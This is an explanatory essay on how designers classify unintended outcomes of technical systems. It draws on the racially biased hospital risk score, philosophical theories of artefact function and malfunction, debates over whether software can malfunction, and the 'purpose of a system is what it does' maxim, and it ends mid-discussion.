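# How designers should classify and respond to unintended outcomes of technical systems

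## Two ways to describe an outcome nobody asked for

An unintended outcome of a technical system is an effect that its designers did not aim to produce, whether or not they foresaw it. Designers can describe such an outcome in two ways. Under the error framing, the outcome is a departure from their goals, so they correct the system and keep the goals. Under the function framing, an outcome that regularly occurs is part of what the system does, even if nobody wanted it, so designers consider changing their goals and the system's surroundings as well as its parts. The choice of framing affects what investigators examine, what designers repair and who is held responsible for any harm.

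### A hospital risk score

Hospitals in the United States run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals rely on software to pick out the patients likely to benefit most. In October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported on one of the largest of these products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Outsiders rarely get detailed access to commercial software, but the researchers had the inputs, the scores, the variable that the developers had trained the model to predict, and the patients' later medical records.

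The software uses a year of insurance claims data to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year. The data include age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile on the list for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor some background data and asked the doctor to consider the programme.

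Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, although the two groups should have been about equally ill if the score tracked need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at equal scores. The score predicted spending well, though. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

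Both findings can be true because the health system spends an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the paper's proposed explanations are other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, along with how doctors treat Black patients and how far those patients trust the health system.

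To measure the gap, the paper simulated a list without it by replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the list from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swap relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which nobody knows when the score is calculated, so 46.5% measures the gap and is probably not what a better product would deliver.

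To see what a developer could do, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data and changed only the label, the variable a model learns to predict. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each new score.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
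| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Selecting patients by chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share who were Black. The new group still accounted for about three-quarters as much spending as the group selected by cost.

The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own records and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A trial label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. On 25 October 2019, the day the paper appeared in *Science*, two New York state agencies wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum division sells the product as Impact Pro. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*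 (2019), they told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) advised health organisations to retrain such models on a better label, and to suspend or abandon any they could not fix.

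### The case under each framing

Suppose the developers adopt the error framing. Their goal was to find patients with complex needs whom extra care could help, and that goal stands. The score missed it because it used spending as a proxy for need, and the health system spends unequally on patients with equal need. The first repair is then to change the label while keeping the same claims data, training procedure, cut-offs and programme. Obermeyer and colleagues tried this with the manufacturer, and it required no new statistical technique.

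The function framing starts from how consistently the gap appears. It appeared in one hospital and again in a dataset more than seventy times as large, and it follows from predicting cost accurately. In this framing, the system ranks people by the care they are likely to receive and then offers more care to those at the top. "System" here includes more than the software. Hospitals use the score partly because their contracts with insurers make them bear some of the financial risk of treatment, so a list of next year's most expensive patients is useful to them as it is.

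Benjamin came close to this view in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary that *Science* published alongside the study. Benjamin wrote that the tool's outputs will remain "racially biased by design" for as long as it predicts costs well, and that the same tool might work similarly for everyone if institutions valued Black patients more. On this view, a hospital would first find out why its equally ill patients get unequal treatment and address the causes, such as transport or who its doctors are. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when they were assigned to a Black doctor.

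A hospital and its supplier could make both repairs, but neither solves the whole problem. Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026), in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, point out that relabelling gave a truer estimate of each patient's need but did not address the unequal spending that had distorted the old estimate. Better access to care would probably take years to show up in claims data, and until then a score trained on cost would keep ranking sicker Black patients too low. For a developer whose product is already in use, changing the label looks like the better first step. If the developer stops there, the problem will probably return in a milder form, because a chronic condition enters the record only when a patient gets to see a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues concede this in the *Playbook*.

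### Specifications, errors and hazards

To engineers, a specification is the explicit statement of what a system must do, including any measure that its builders optimise. The core of the risk score's specification was to predict a patient's total medical spending over the next year. Spending was a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of what they want to measure, in this case the need for care. The designers had to use some proxy, since no hospital database records future health needs.

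An implementation error is a mismatch between the specification and the system as built. The developers would have made one if the software had predicted spending well for White patients but badly for Black patients. The *Playbook* gives a real example, the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs. Blood oxygen is the right quantity to estimate, but the device performs poorly in Black patients, probably because its makers trained the algorithm mostly on White patients. A specification error is a mismatch between the specification and what its authors, or other people affected by the system, needed. Choosing total spending as the label was a specification error for any hospital that needed to rank patients by illness.

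Different checks catch these errors. Verification checks whether the builders met the specification, and validation checks whether the specification was the right one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the customary wording of the two questions as "did we build the system right" and "did we build the right system?" The risk score passed verification when its predictions were compared with actual spending, but failed validation when it was compared with patients' illnesses.

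A team that ran only the first check would have found nothing wrong. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds. One reason, given in the *Playbook*, is that no routine check can reveal a wrong target until a person has said what the right one would be.

Mistaking a specification error for an implementation error can also make matters worse. A team that blames poor prediction will often give its model more data. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved that this can backfire when the model learns from a proxy. Their result applies when an extra input, given the other inputs, is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the true outcome. If the model's prediction is linear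 in that input, adding it makes the estimate of the true outcome worse on average, even as the estimate of the proxy improves.

Their example is the use of arrests as a proxy for crime. Two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, that person has probably committed fewer offences than the other but is more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better but crimes worse.

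The safety engineering terms "loss" and "hazard" do not depend on the specification. A loss is a harm that people want to avoid, such as a patient's diabetes going unmanaged until it becomes an emergency. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss. In the hospital, the hazard was a list that placed a sicker patient below the cut-off and a healthier one above it. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen when no component has failed. This hazard arose without a component failure, since the model predicted what its developers had trained it to predict and the cut-off sorted patients as the hospital had arranged.

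The doctors who reviewed referrals corrected little of the problem. Their decisions, along with various administrative rules, produced a programme that was 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from among those with similar scores.

### What it does, what it was for and who answers

People arguing about a case like this often treat three questions as one: what the system does, what its makers meant it to do, and who is accountable for the result.

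Data can settle whether the first description is true. The score ranks patients by expected spending, which places Black patients below White patients who are no sicker. The manufacturer reproduced this finding.

Judging whether an outcome was intended requires evidence about what people wanted, and the people involved wanted different things. Obermeyer and colleagues took the stated goal to be predicting complex health needs, while UnitedHealth said the model was for predicting cost. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that the programmes aimed partly to save money. Predicting cost was also the industry's usual practice, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they did it. Taken literally, UnitedHealth denied an implementation error but did not address whether there was a specification error. Benjamin's complaint was that the people who design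 and adopt such tools do not think carefully about systemic racism. This is a charge of neglect, although the phrase "by design" can be misread as an accusation of intent.

Neither answer determines who is accountable. New York's regulators called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", in a letter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Those who could be accountable include the developer that chose the label, the hospital that tied places in a programme to the score, and the doctors who reviewed the referrals. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests gaps in understanding among data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians. Such gaps may well explain how the problem survived for so long, but they don't establish who had a duty to know better.

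### The decisions in order

A designer who learns of an outcome like this must make a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones.

1. Choose the standard. The outcome may count as a failure against the function the developers planned, against the use the buyers relied on, or against the part the product plays in the wider health system.
2. Decide how far regular behaviour is evidence of purpose. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer held that the purpose of a system is what it does, a maxim that would make unequal selection a purpose of the risk score.
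3. Establish what people intended, foresaw or could have foreseen. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients with the same needs.
4. Locate the cause: in the build, in the specification, in interactions between parts that each work, or in the goal.
5. Pick a method of analysis, knowing that a search for broken parts would have cleared the risk score.
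6. Work out whether anyone specified the behaviour at all. People chose the risk score's target, but an AI model can also learn behaviour in training that nobody wrote down.
7. Select a repair, and a measurement that could show it had failed. For the risk score that means comparing illness at equal scores again, since high accuracy on the new label would prove no more than high accuracy on the old one did.
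8. Determine what to report and to whom, and who is liable for the harm already done.

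## Choosing the standard: what counts as an artefact's function

Whether an outcome is a malfunction depends on what the product was supposed to do. For a kettle, this is so obvious that people rarely state it. But the supplier of the hospital risk score and the researchers described its purpose differently, so they could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether it had failed.

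Philosophers have four main ways of deciding the function of an artefact, an object made for a practical end. They can base it on what the designers intended, what the item contributes to a larger system, why people have kept making things of that kind, or a plan of use that someone can justify. All four give the same answer for most kettles, but their answers differ when buyers put a product to a new use or when several organisations shape it with different aims.

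### What the designers intended

On the most familiar view, an artefact's function is its design function, which is what its designers meant it to do. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, builds a definition of malfunction on this view. An event is a malfunction if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The artefact fails to perform its intended function, and performing that function is physically possible.
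2. The failure occurs when a competent operator tries to use the artefact for that function, under the conditions its makers designed it for.

Each qualification rules out some failures. Inventors spent centuries building perpetual motion machines, but Baker does not call the machines' failures malfunctions because no such machine could have worked. For the same reason, Baker excludes an amulet that fails to protect its wearer. A car with an empty tank has not malfunctioned either, since nobody designs a car to run without fuel. A computer that a two-year-old cannot operate has also not malfunctioned.

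Many failures remain, and Baker's examples of their causes include soft metal in a key, too much sand in a library's mortar, damage to the space shuttle Columbia during take-off, and the design of the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode on impact. The Pinto's fault lay in its design, so a car could malfunction even if the factory had built it exactly to plan.

Whether the Pinto's tank malfunctioned also depends, by this definition, on which conditions its makers designed it for. The tank held its petrol in ordinary driving, and its failure in a crash was a malfunction only if crashes were among those conditions. A manufacturer that planned for fewer conditions would therefore have fewer malfunctions. An investigator would also want to know which conditions the designers ought to have planned for, which this definition doesn't specify.

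Reuse causes more trouble for the view that the first makers' intentions fix an artefact's function. *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas, 2009) discusses aspirin, which people take occasionally in a high dose for pain and daily in a low dose to prevent blood clots. The second use came later, so on this view a batch that relieved headaches but did nothing for clots would not have malfunctioned. That seems wrong for heart patients who take it to prevent clots. Shared design raises a similar problem, because a supplier, a buyer and a regulator may all shape a product and want different things from it.

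A defender of the view can reply that whoever worked out the low-dose regimen was a designer too, and that each intention belongs to a named person or organisation. That seems fair, but it means a product can have more than one intended function, so somebody still has to choose whose intention to use as the standard.

### What the item contributes to a larger system

A causal-role function is what a part or artefact contributes to the working of a larger system, whatever anyone intended. The idea comes from Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975). In slightly simplified form, the definition runs as follows. An item *x* has the function of doing *F* in a system *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of how *s* is able to do *G*, if and only if:

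- *x* is capable of doing *F* in *s*, and
- *A* adequately explains the system's ability to do *G*, partly by citing *x*'s ability to do *F*.

The heart's function is to pump because the standard explanation of how the circulatory system carries oxygen, food and waste cites the heart's ability to pump. Cummins also gives the example of an assembly-line worker, who can do many things but whose function is whichever of them explains how the line turns out its product. If the line makes several products, an ability that is irrelevant to one may be the worker's function for another. A function is therefore always relative to the capacity somebody wants to explain.

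One objection is that this allows too many functions. The heartbeat helps explain the circulatory system's throbbing noise, but few people would call making noise the heart's function. Cummins answers that analysing a system's ability has little point when its parts have much the same ability, because their organisation then explains very little. Pumping is a different kind of ability from transport, and it produces transport only within an organised system. Cummins admits that how much such an analysis explains is a matter of degree.

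This account suits designers who adopt the function framing. In a footnote, Cummins notes that a device meant to prevent accidents may be unable to prevent them, and he lists complex computers among the things whose real and intended functions are likely to differ.

The same footnote points towards the main objection. If an item must be able to do *F* to have the function of doing *F*, then a pump that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping, and so has not failed to perform it. Critics have made this objection for decades, and many defenders concede it. The philosopher Christopher Boorse, for example, accepts that opening cans is only the intended function of a can opener that cannot open them, not its function without qualification.

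*Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* (2023) offers a better reply by arguing that "capable" means little until someone states the conditions. A faulty carburettor cannot mix air and fuel in the right ratio as it stands, but it can after a repair. The engine's ability to run depends on the carburettor's ability to mix, whatever conditions each requires, so the carburettor keeps its function. It is dysfunctional because it needs more than the normal conditions to perform.

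This keeps the word "dysfunction" usable, but someone still has to decide which conditions are normal. The article deliberately leaves that open, and mentions statistics, evolutionary history, designers' intentions and human attitudes as possible grounds for the decision. Designers can therefore use a causal-role analysis to work out what their product does in its surroundings, but they need one of the other accounts to conclude that it ought to do something else.

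### Why people keep making it

Millikan, in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984), defines function by history instead. Very roughly, an item's "proper function" is whatever its ancestors did that helps explain why items of that kind still exist. Hearts have the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which helped their owners survive and have offspring with hearts. A diseased heart belongs to the same lineage, so its function is still to pump, even if it no longer can. This account therefore explains malfunction much more easily than Cummins's does.

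The philosopher Beth Preston has applied this kind of account to artefacts, which form lineages because manufacturers copy designs that have sold. Preston also noticed that a lineage can flourish even though none of its members has ever done what people value it for. Toyoshima and Jansen, in *Malfunctioning Artifacts* (2025), describe these "phantom functions" as functions that a kind of artefact is by its nature unable to perform, such as a charm's function of warding off evil spirits. A commercial product could come close to having a phantom function if buyers renewed their contracts every year because of a benefit that nobody had measured.

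Cummins had already objected to historical accounts of function in biology. Many single-celled freshwater organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water. Some marine species also have the sac, although they tend to lose water rather than gain it, and the explanation for its presence is almost certainly the same in both. Cummins concluded that what a part does has no influence on the processes that put it there. The objection is weaker for artefacts, because a manufacturer can look at how the last model performed before deciding to make another.

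New products are harder for a historical account to explain, because the first of a kind has no ancestors. Millikan answers that such an item can derive its function from its maker's intentions. That works, but it makes function depend on designers' intentions again, which brings back the question of whose intentions to use. Houkes and Vermaas concluded in 2009 that every existing theory of this type failed to fit artefacts.

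Millikan has remarked that Cummins's discussion had an entirely different aim from her own. This seems right, and it makes the dispute less serious. A causal-role analysis explains how a system works, and a history explains why one of its parts is there. Someone investigating an unintended outcome may well need both explanations.

### A plan of use that someone can justify

Houkes and Vermaas start from what people do with things. A use plan is a series of considered actions, involving at least one object, that someone takes to reach a goal. Making coffee involves putting water in the pot, filling the filter with grounds and so on, and the percolator and the grounds each have a part in the plan. A person can justifiably call a capacity of an object its function, relative to a use plan, when three conditions hold:

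1. The person believes that the object has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of it.
2. The person can justify both beliefs by some body of evidence or theory.
3. The person either passed the plan and these beliefs on to others, or received the plan along with testimony that its designer held them.

Defining functions by use plans explains reuse. An aspirin tablet belongs to two use plans, so it has two functions. Side effects don't count as functions, because the plan for driving a car relies on its capacity to carry people, not on its capacity to pollute or make noise.

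In their account of malfunction, Houkes and Vermaas distinguish two ways of using a thing. Proper use follows a plan that has social standing, usually because recognised designers drew it up. Rational use follows an effective plan for reaching the goal. The same plan usually supports both, but designers make mistakes, so a user can follow the official instructions faithfully and still not get the promised result.

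The drawback of this flexibility is that one thing can have many functions. Houkes and Vermaas point out that the Rhine is an industrial coolant along one stretch and swimming water along another, and that a phone belongs to so many plans that it seems to be many things at once. They reply that some plans have more standing than others. For example, people open paint cans with screwdrivers, but no one would classify a screwdriver as a paint-can opener.

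Another objection is that the explanation now comes from the plans, and the functions hardly matter. Houkes and Vermaas more or less accept this in a later chapter, *Malfunctioning* (2010). This may disappoint a philosopher who wanted a theory of functions, but it helps designers, because a use plan leaves traces in manuals, training material and contracts, which an investigator can compare with what users did. The demand for justification also prompts the investigator to ask what evidence anyone had that the plan would work.

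### The four accounts applied to the risk score

The table applies each account to the hospital risk score and its ranking of Black patients below equally ill White patients.

| Account | Function of the score | Was the unequal ranking a malfunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' intention | Predicting cost, according to the supplier; finding patients with complex needs, according to the researchers | No, if the designers meant it to predict cost. Yes, if they meant it to find need, because the design was defective |
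| Causal role | Depends on the capacity under study, such as the hospital's control of costs or its delivery of care to the sickest | Not by this account alone. The score helps more with costs than with care, but calling that a failure takes a further standard |
| Selection history | Whatever earlier versions did that kept hospitals buying them | No, if hospitals kept buying it for its cost predictions. Yes, if they kept buying it because it found ill patients |
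| Justified use plan | Selecting patients for extra care, if someone could justify the belief that ranking by cost would do it | Yes, if that belief was justified at the time. If it was not, the score never had this function and the plan itself was at fault |

Evidence could settle most of these conditions. Sales records and contracts would show why hospitals bought the product, and the supplier's validation studies would show what it had grounds to believe. But no record could settle which row to choose.

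### When groups disagree about whether it works

The accounts so far assume that once people agree on a function, they can tell whether a product performs it. Pinch and Bijker questioned this in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). They borrowed a principle from sociologists of science, who held that true and false beliefs should be explained in the same way. A sociologist should explain the acceptance of X-rays, which exist, in the same way as the acceptance of N-rays, which do not. Applied to technology, the principle means that historians have to explain how people came to agree that a machine worked, and cannot explain its success by saying that it did.

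Their best-known case is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists some of the groups who had a view of it, including its producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether. The athletic riders liked its speed and did not mind a little danger, but many other people considered it unsafe. The air-filled tyre also divided opinion. Its inventor offered it as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists did not see as a problem, but they changed their minds about the tyre when it won races. In *The Social Construction of Technology*, Klein and Kleinman summarise the approach as holding that groups may have different definitions of a working technology.

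Designers need only a weak reading of the claim, which is that groups choose different tests and a machine can pass one group's test while failing another's. The risk score, for example, predicted spending accurately but ranked illness badly. The stronger reading, that a machine works whenever enough people agree that it does, looks too strong because high-wheelers threw riders over the handlebars whatever anyone thought of them.

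Designers then have to decide whose test to apply. Researchers using this approach find the relevant groups by looking for people who talk about the artefact, which leaves out anyone who has never heard of it. According to STS Infrastructures' *The social construction of technological systems*, Russell criticised the approach for missing sections of society outside the dominant ones. Patients whom the score ranked too low, for example, would have had little reason to know that it existed, and so would have had no opinion on whether it worked.

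One reasonable answer is to give different people authority over different matters. Whoever wrote the specification is best placed to explain what it required. The people who use the product can judge whether it helps them do what they use it for. People who could be harmed should have a say in which losses count, and if they do not know about the product, its designers have to find them. If these judgements conflict, averaging them would hide the disagreement, which an investigator needs to know about.

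### Whether software can malfunction

Philosophers developed the accounts above with hearts, hammers and cars in mind. Software is different because its copies are identical, and some philosophers have concluded that it cannot malfunction in the ordinary way.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artefact dysfunctions when it performs its function less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect from things of its type. An example is a starter motor with missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the car. An artefact misfunctions when it can do what it should but also has unwanted side effects. Olympus recalled one such artefact, a film camera that took good pictures but could overheat and burn the person holding it.

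Floridi and colleagues treat safety as a constraint on how a camera performs its function, not as part of the function. A critic could object that the function is to take pictures without burning anyone, in which case the Olympus camera did dysfunction. Floridi and colleagues reply that the list of effects to rule out would then never end, because it would also have to include smoke, smells, distracting noises and interference with other appliances.

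A product can have bad side effects without misfunctioning, as petrol cars do when they pollute in normal use. Floridi and colleagues hold that a side effect counts as a misfunction only if it is avoidable, meaning that a comparable product with the same function does not have it and is available without extraordinary effort. They contrast the car with a gas oven that scorched the kitchen floor because its makers left out a heat shield. Other ovens cook without damaging floors, so this one misfunctioned, although none of its parts had failed. They expected the verdict on petrol cars to change as cleaner vehicles reached a similar price. If they are right, an unchanged product can start to misfunction because a comparable one without the side effect has become available.

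Their argument about software also needs the distinction between a type, such as a particular model of camera, and its tokens, the individual cameras. It runs roughly like this:

1. A token dysfunctions only if it does worse than people can justifiably expect from tokens of its type.
2. All copies of a piece of software carry out the same instructions.
3. If one copy does worse than another, the cause is the hardware or some other piece of software, such as a faulty compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions.
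4. So no copy dysfunctions in its own right.
5. If every copy falls short of what people wanted, the type has a design error, and its copies perform that mistaken design correctly.

Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but by mistake writes one that adds them. Floridi and colleagues judge each copy of the program by whether it adds, and every copy does so without fault. There is still an implementation error, because the specification called for multiplication, and the programmer still has to fix it. But Floridi and colleagues attribute the failure to the people who designed the software, not to the software itself. Some programmers share this view. The blog Entropic Thoughts describes software as "pure design", which can contain errors but cannot fail.

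They allow that software can misfunction, but only in comparison with another program. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user types in English, switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text. If OpenOffice Writer does the same job without restarting, Word misfunctions. If Word were the only word processor, it would be compared with a possible program that met the same requirements without restarting. They still doubt that this is a genuine malfunction, because it always results from an error in the design or specification.

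For the risk score, the comparison would be with a model trained on chronic conditions instead of cost. That model picked out sicker patients, which suggests that the side effect was avoidable. But the two products are comparable only if they have the same function. The original score misfunctions if that function is to select patients for care, but not if it is to predict cost, which the alternative does less well. The distinction helps to describe the harm, but someone still has to choose the function.

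de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument. They find two assumptions in it. One is complete control, the idea that engineers fully determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write. The other is self-containedness, the idea that the software is a single unit with clear edges. Against complete control, they argue that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. Against self-containedness, they point out that many people and organisations now have a hand in making and running a program. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, with no hardware failure and no design error.

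Their point about complexity is probably the weaker of the two replies to Floridi and colleagues, who could answer that a design error nobody can find is still a design error. It is a stronger objection to the blame that follows from claiming that software never malfunctions. If that claim is true, software engineers are responsible for every failure not due to hardware, which is more than anyone asks of the makers of other artefacts. That burden is hard to justify if even excellent engineers cannot find all the faults.

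When many hands contribute to a system, it can be hard to tell whether a failure lies in its design. In December 2007, an update to the online game EVE Online included a file called boot.ini, which was also the name of a file the operating system needed to start, and thousands of computers would not start up. Floridi and colleagues trace the failure to the game's design, which seems fair because its developers could have checked the name. It is harder to blame the design of a program that relies on a remote service run by another company. If that company changes the service for some customers first, two identical copies of the program will behave differently on two sound machines, even though the program's design was adequate when its developers finished it. In a short summary of the paper, de Haas (2025) writes that questions about what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it generally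 have no single, clear answer.

In practice, an investigator persuaded by Floridi and colleagues would examine the design documents and the code, while one persuaded by de Haas and Houkes would also check which versions, settings and outside services each copy was using at the time. For modern software, checking all of these seems safer, even for an investigator who expects to find a design error.

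### Recording the standard

Toyoshima and Jansen report that philosophers do not broadly agree about what functions are, and that there are so many theories of malfunction that even a general overview is difficult. They start from a formula meant to be neutral between the theories: a material artefact is malfunctioning if and only if it has some function and does not perform it in the way it is supposed to. They set software aside as a potentially much harder case.

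Their analysis reveals a disagreement about reuse that designers are likely to meet. If someone uses a pebble as a paperweight and a strong gust blows the papers away, Toyoshima and Jansen count the pebble as malfunctioning, because its user intended it to hold the papers down. Floridi and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a telephone that makes a poor doorstop is not a dysfunctional doorstop, because it was never a doorstop. When customers find a new use for a product, its supplier will naturally prefer Floridi and colleagues' view, while the customers will prefer Toyoshima and Jansen's.

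Toyoshima and Jansen also take up Jansen's earlier distinction between having a malfunction and malfunctioning. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug has a malfunction while it sits in the garage, because it would not start if anyone tried. It is malfunctioning only when someone tries and it does not start. An incident report can record both, since a fault may exist for years before it affects anyone.

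Because the theory is so unsettled, readers learn very little from a verdict of "malfunction" or "working as designed" alone. A workable rule is that anyone who records such a verdict should also record the standard behind it. Five entries are usually enough, shown here for the risk score.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One copy, a version, the product with its settings, or the whole service | The cost-trained score with the hospital's cut-offs |
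| Function | What the item was supposed to do, in one sentence | Select the patients with the greatest need for extra care |
| Source of the function | The person, group or document that sets it, such as a specification, contract, manual or record of actual use | The programme's goal, as the researchers understood it |
| Users and conditions | Who used the item, on what, and whether anyone had planned for that | Hospital staff ranking insured patients, as planned |
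| Comparison | The specification, other copies, or a comparable product | The same data with chronic conditions as the label |

The score failed by this standard. The investigator should then judge it again, this time taking its function from the supplier's statement that the model was for predicting cost. It did not fail by that standard. When the two verdicts differ, the investigator should record both and name who holds each one. The people responsible for the product then have to decide which standard it should meet before they decide what to repair.

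## Whether behaviour shows what a system is for

The maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) is the best-known statement of the idea that a product's behaviour determines what it is for. If this were true, designers would not need to choose a standard. They could observe what the product regularly did and call that its purpose, whatever the supplier and the buyers had intended. The maxim goes further than a causal-role analysis, which makes no claim about purpose.

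### What Beer used the maxim for

The maxim was coined by Stafford Beer, a management consultant and cybernetician (someone who studies control and communication in machines, living things and organisations). He used it in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) and often repeated it in talks. In *What is cybernetics?*, the text of a talk at the University of Valladolid, Beer (2002) recommended it as a starting point. People tend to explain an organisation by its good intentions or their own expectations, and Beer thought they would understand more if they began with the facts of its behaviour.

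Beer's examples in the 1979 book were half joking. A car company moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that Beer's car developed new faults before his garage could mend the old ones. The company may have done this to tie up less money in stock, but to Beer it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He also concluded that the railway network existed to discourage him from travelling by rail, since his home in west Wales was forty miles from a main line station. He admitted that such conclusions could be absurd, and used them to show that the observer assigns the purpose. An article in Quality Digest explains that observers choose which variables make up a "system" and where its edges are, so they choose its purpose too. If so, a purpose in Beer's sense is not evidence of what anyone at the car company wanted.

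Beer wrote more narrowly in *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* (1985) that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it "constantly fails to do". The quotation page *Anthony Stafford Beer* quotes this remark directly after the maxim. This test can only rule purposes out. Under it, a supplier could not claim that a product existed to find the sickest patients if it constantly failed to find them, but that failure would not show that the product existed to pass over Black patients.

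Beer explained constant failure without assuming a hidden purpose. He relied on the law of requisite variety, which he took from the psychiatrist Ross Ashby. "Variety" means the number of states that an observer can tell apart. Suppose a regulator faces twelve kinds of disturbance, each of which leads to a different outcome if the regulator always responds in the same way. With two responses available, it can at best reduce the number of outcomes to six, and with three, to four. If only one outcome is acceptable, a regulator with so few responses will keep failing, however hard its staff try. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) wrote that police procedures lack the variety to suppress crime and that the Finance Act lacks the variety to control tax evasion. He thought that both could be redesigned, and he did not suggest that the police wanted crime.

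Some later writers take the maxim much further. Dash (2024), a technology writer, accepts that stated values help to show what people intended, but argues that an organisation's outputs are the "ultimate truth" about it, and that all the harmful systems around us are therefore "working correctly". The claim about outputs is reasonable as a view of what matters morally, but saying that these systems are working correctly treats every output as a success, which is a separate claim and much harder to defend.

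### Alexander's counterexamples

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised the maxim that a system's purpose is what it does by applying it literally. If it were true, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, the purpose of the Ukrainian army would be to reach a long stalemate with Russia, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide. These conclusions are absurd because cancer is hard to cure, the army's enemy is also trying to win, and the emissions are a side effect of carrying passengers.

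Many readers replied that Alexander had missed the point, and he answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025). His best argument is about prediction. The hospital would eventually adopt a cheap, easy policy that would cure more people. If the cure rate were about to rise to 70%, the hospital would immediately dismiss anyone who proposed bringing it back to 66% by driving a good doctor to drink. "Cure as many as possible" predicts both reactions and "cure 66%" predicts neither, so Alexander sees no use in calling the second one a purpose.

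He makes the same argument against Beer's narrower remark. His example is Iran's intelligence service, which has consistently failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. We can predict that the service will question security staff and intercept messages only if we assume that it is trying to keep the agents out. An organisation can therefore be structured around a goal that it constantly fails to achieve.

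Alexander also objects that the word "system" can lump together groups that work against each other. A reader had suggested that groups paid to reduce homelessness in San Francisco must really exist to collect the money, since homelessness had got worse. As Alexander understands it, some groups build shelters while others defend homeless people's rights, including the right not to be forced into a shelter. Each does roughly what it claims to do, and their efforts cancel out. Viewed as one system, the groups preserve homelessness, although nobody in them is trying to.

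Alexander does accept a weaker claim. If a system consistently fails at its stated purpose and people do not change it, an observer should consider whether it is succeeding at another purpose that matters more to them. He objects to a slogan that makes this the only possible explanation.

### Three ways to save part of the maxim

Aashish Reddy, one of the readers Alexander answered, replied at greater length in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*, which defends the maxim as a rule of thumb for cases where an organisation's structure produces the outcome. Britain's civil service may aim to innovate rapidly, but it rewards caution, so its slowness is a fair guide to what it is for. The rule fails where the task itself is hard. Even a perfectly designed hospital could not cure everyone, and the Ukrainian army could do little differently to end the stalemate.

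Reddy also distinguishes the goals of people from the purposes of systems. A bird's wings are for flying, though nobody designed them. An institution's founders, current leaders and staff may all want different things, and an average of their goals might be something none of them wants. Alexander treats "purpose" and "goal" as synonyms, though he agrees that people may need to speak of purpose in systems nobody designed. This disagreement is mostly about words. The more serious problem with the rule of thumb is that an observer must first find out whether structure or difficulty caused the outcome, which is most of the work the rule was supposed to save.

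A reader called Rob, whom Alexander quotes, offers a different defence. He thinks that people who keep a system going once they know its results have tacitly accepted those results. He points out that Beer was a consultant, whose clients would describe a system that did not achieve its stated purpose, then defend it against change by restating that purpose. Rob cites a joke in which a man gets a new cat from the shelter each time coyotes eat his outdoor cat, and a neighbour remarks that he seems to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes.

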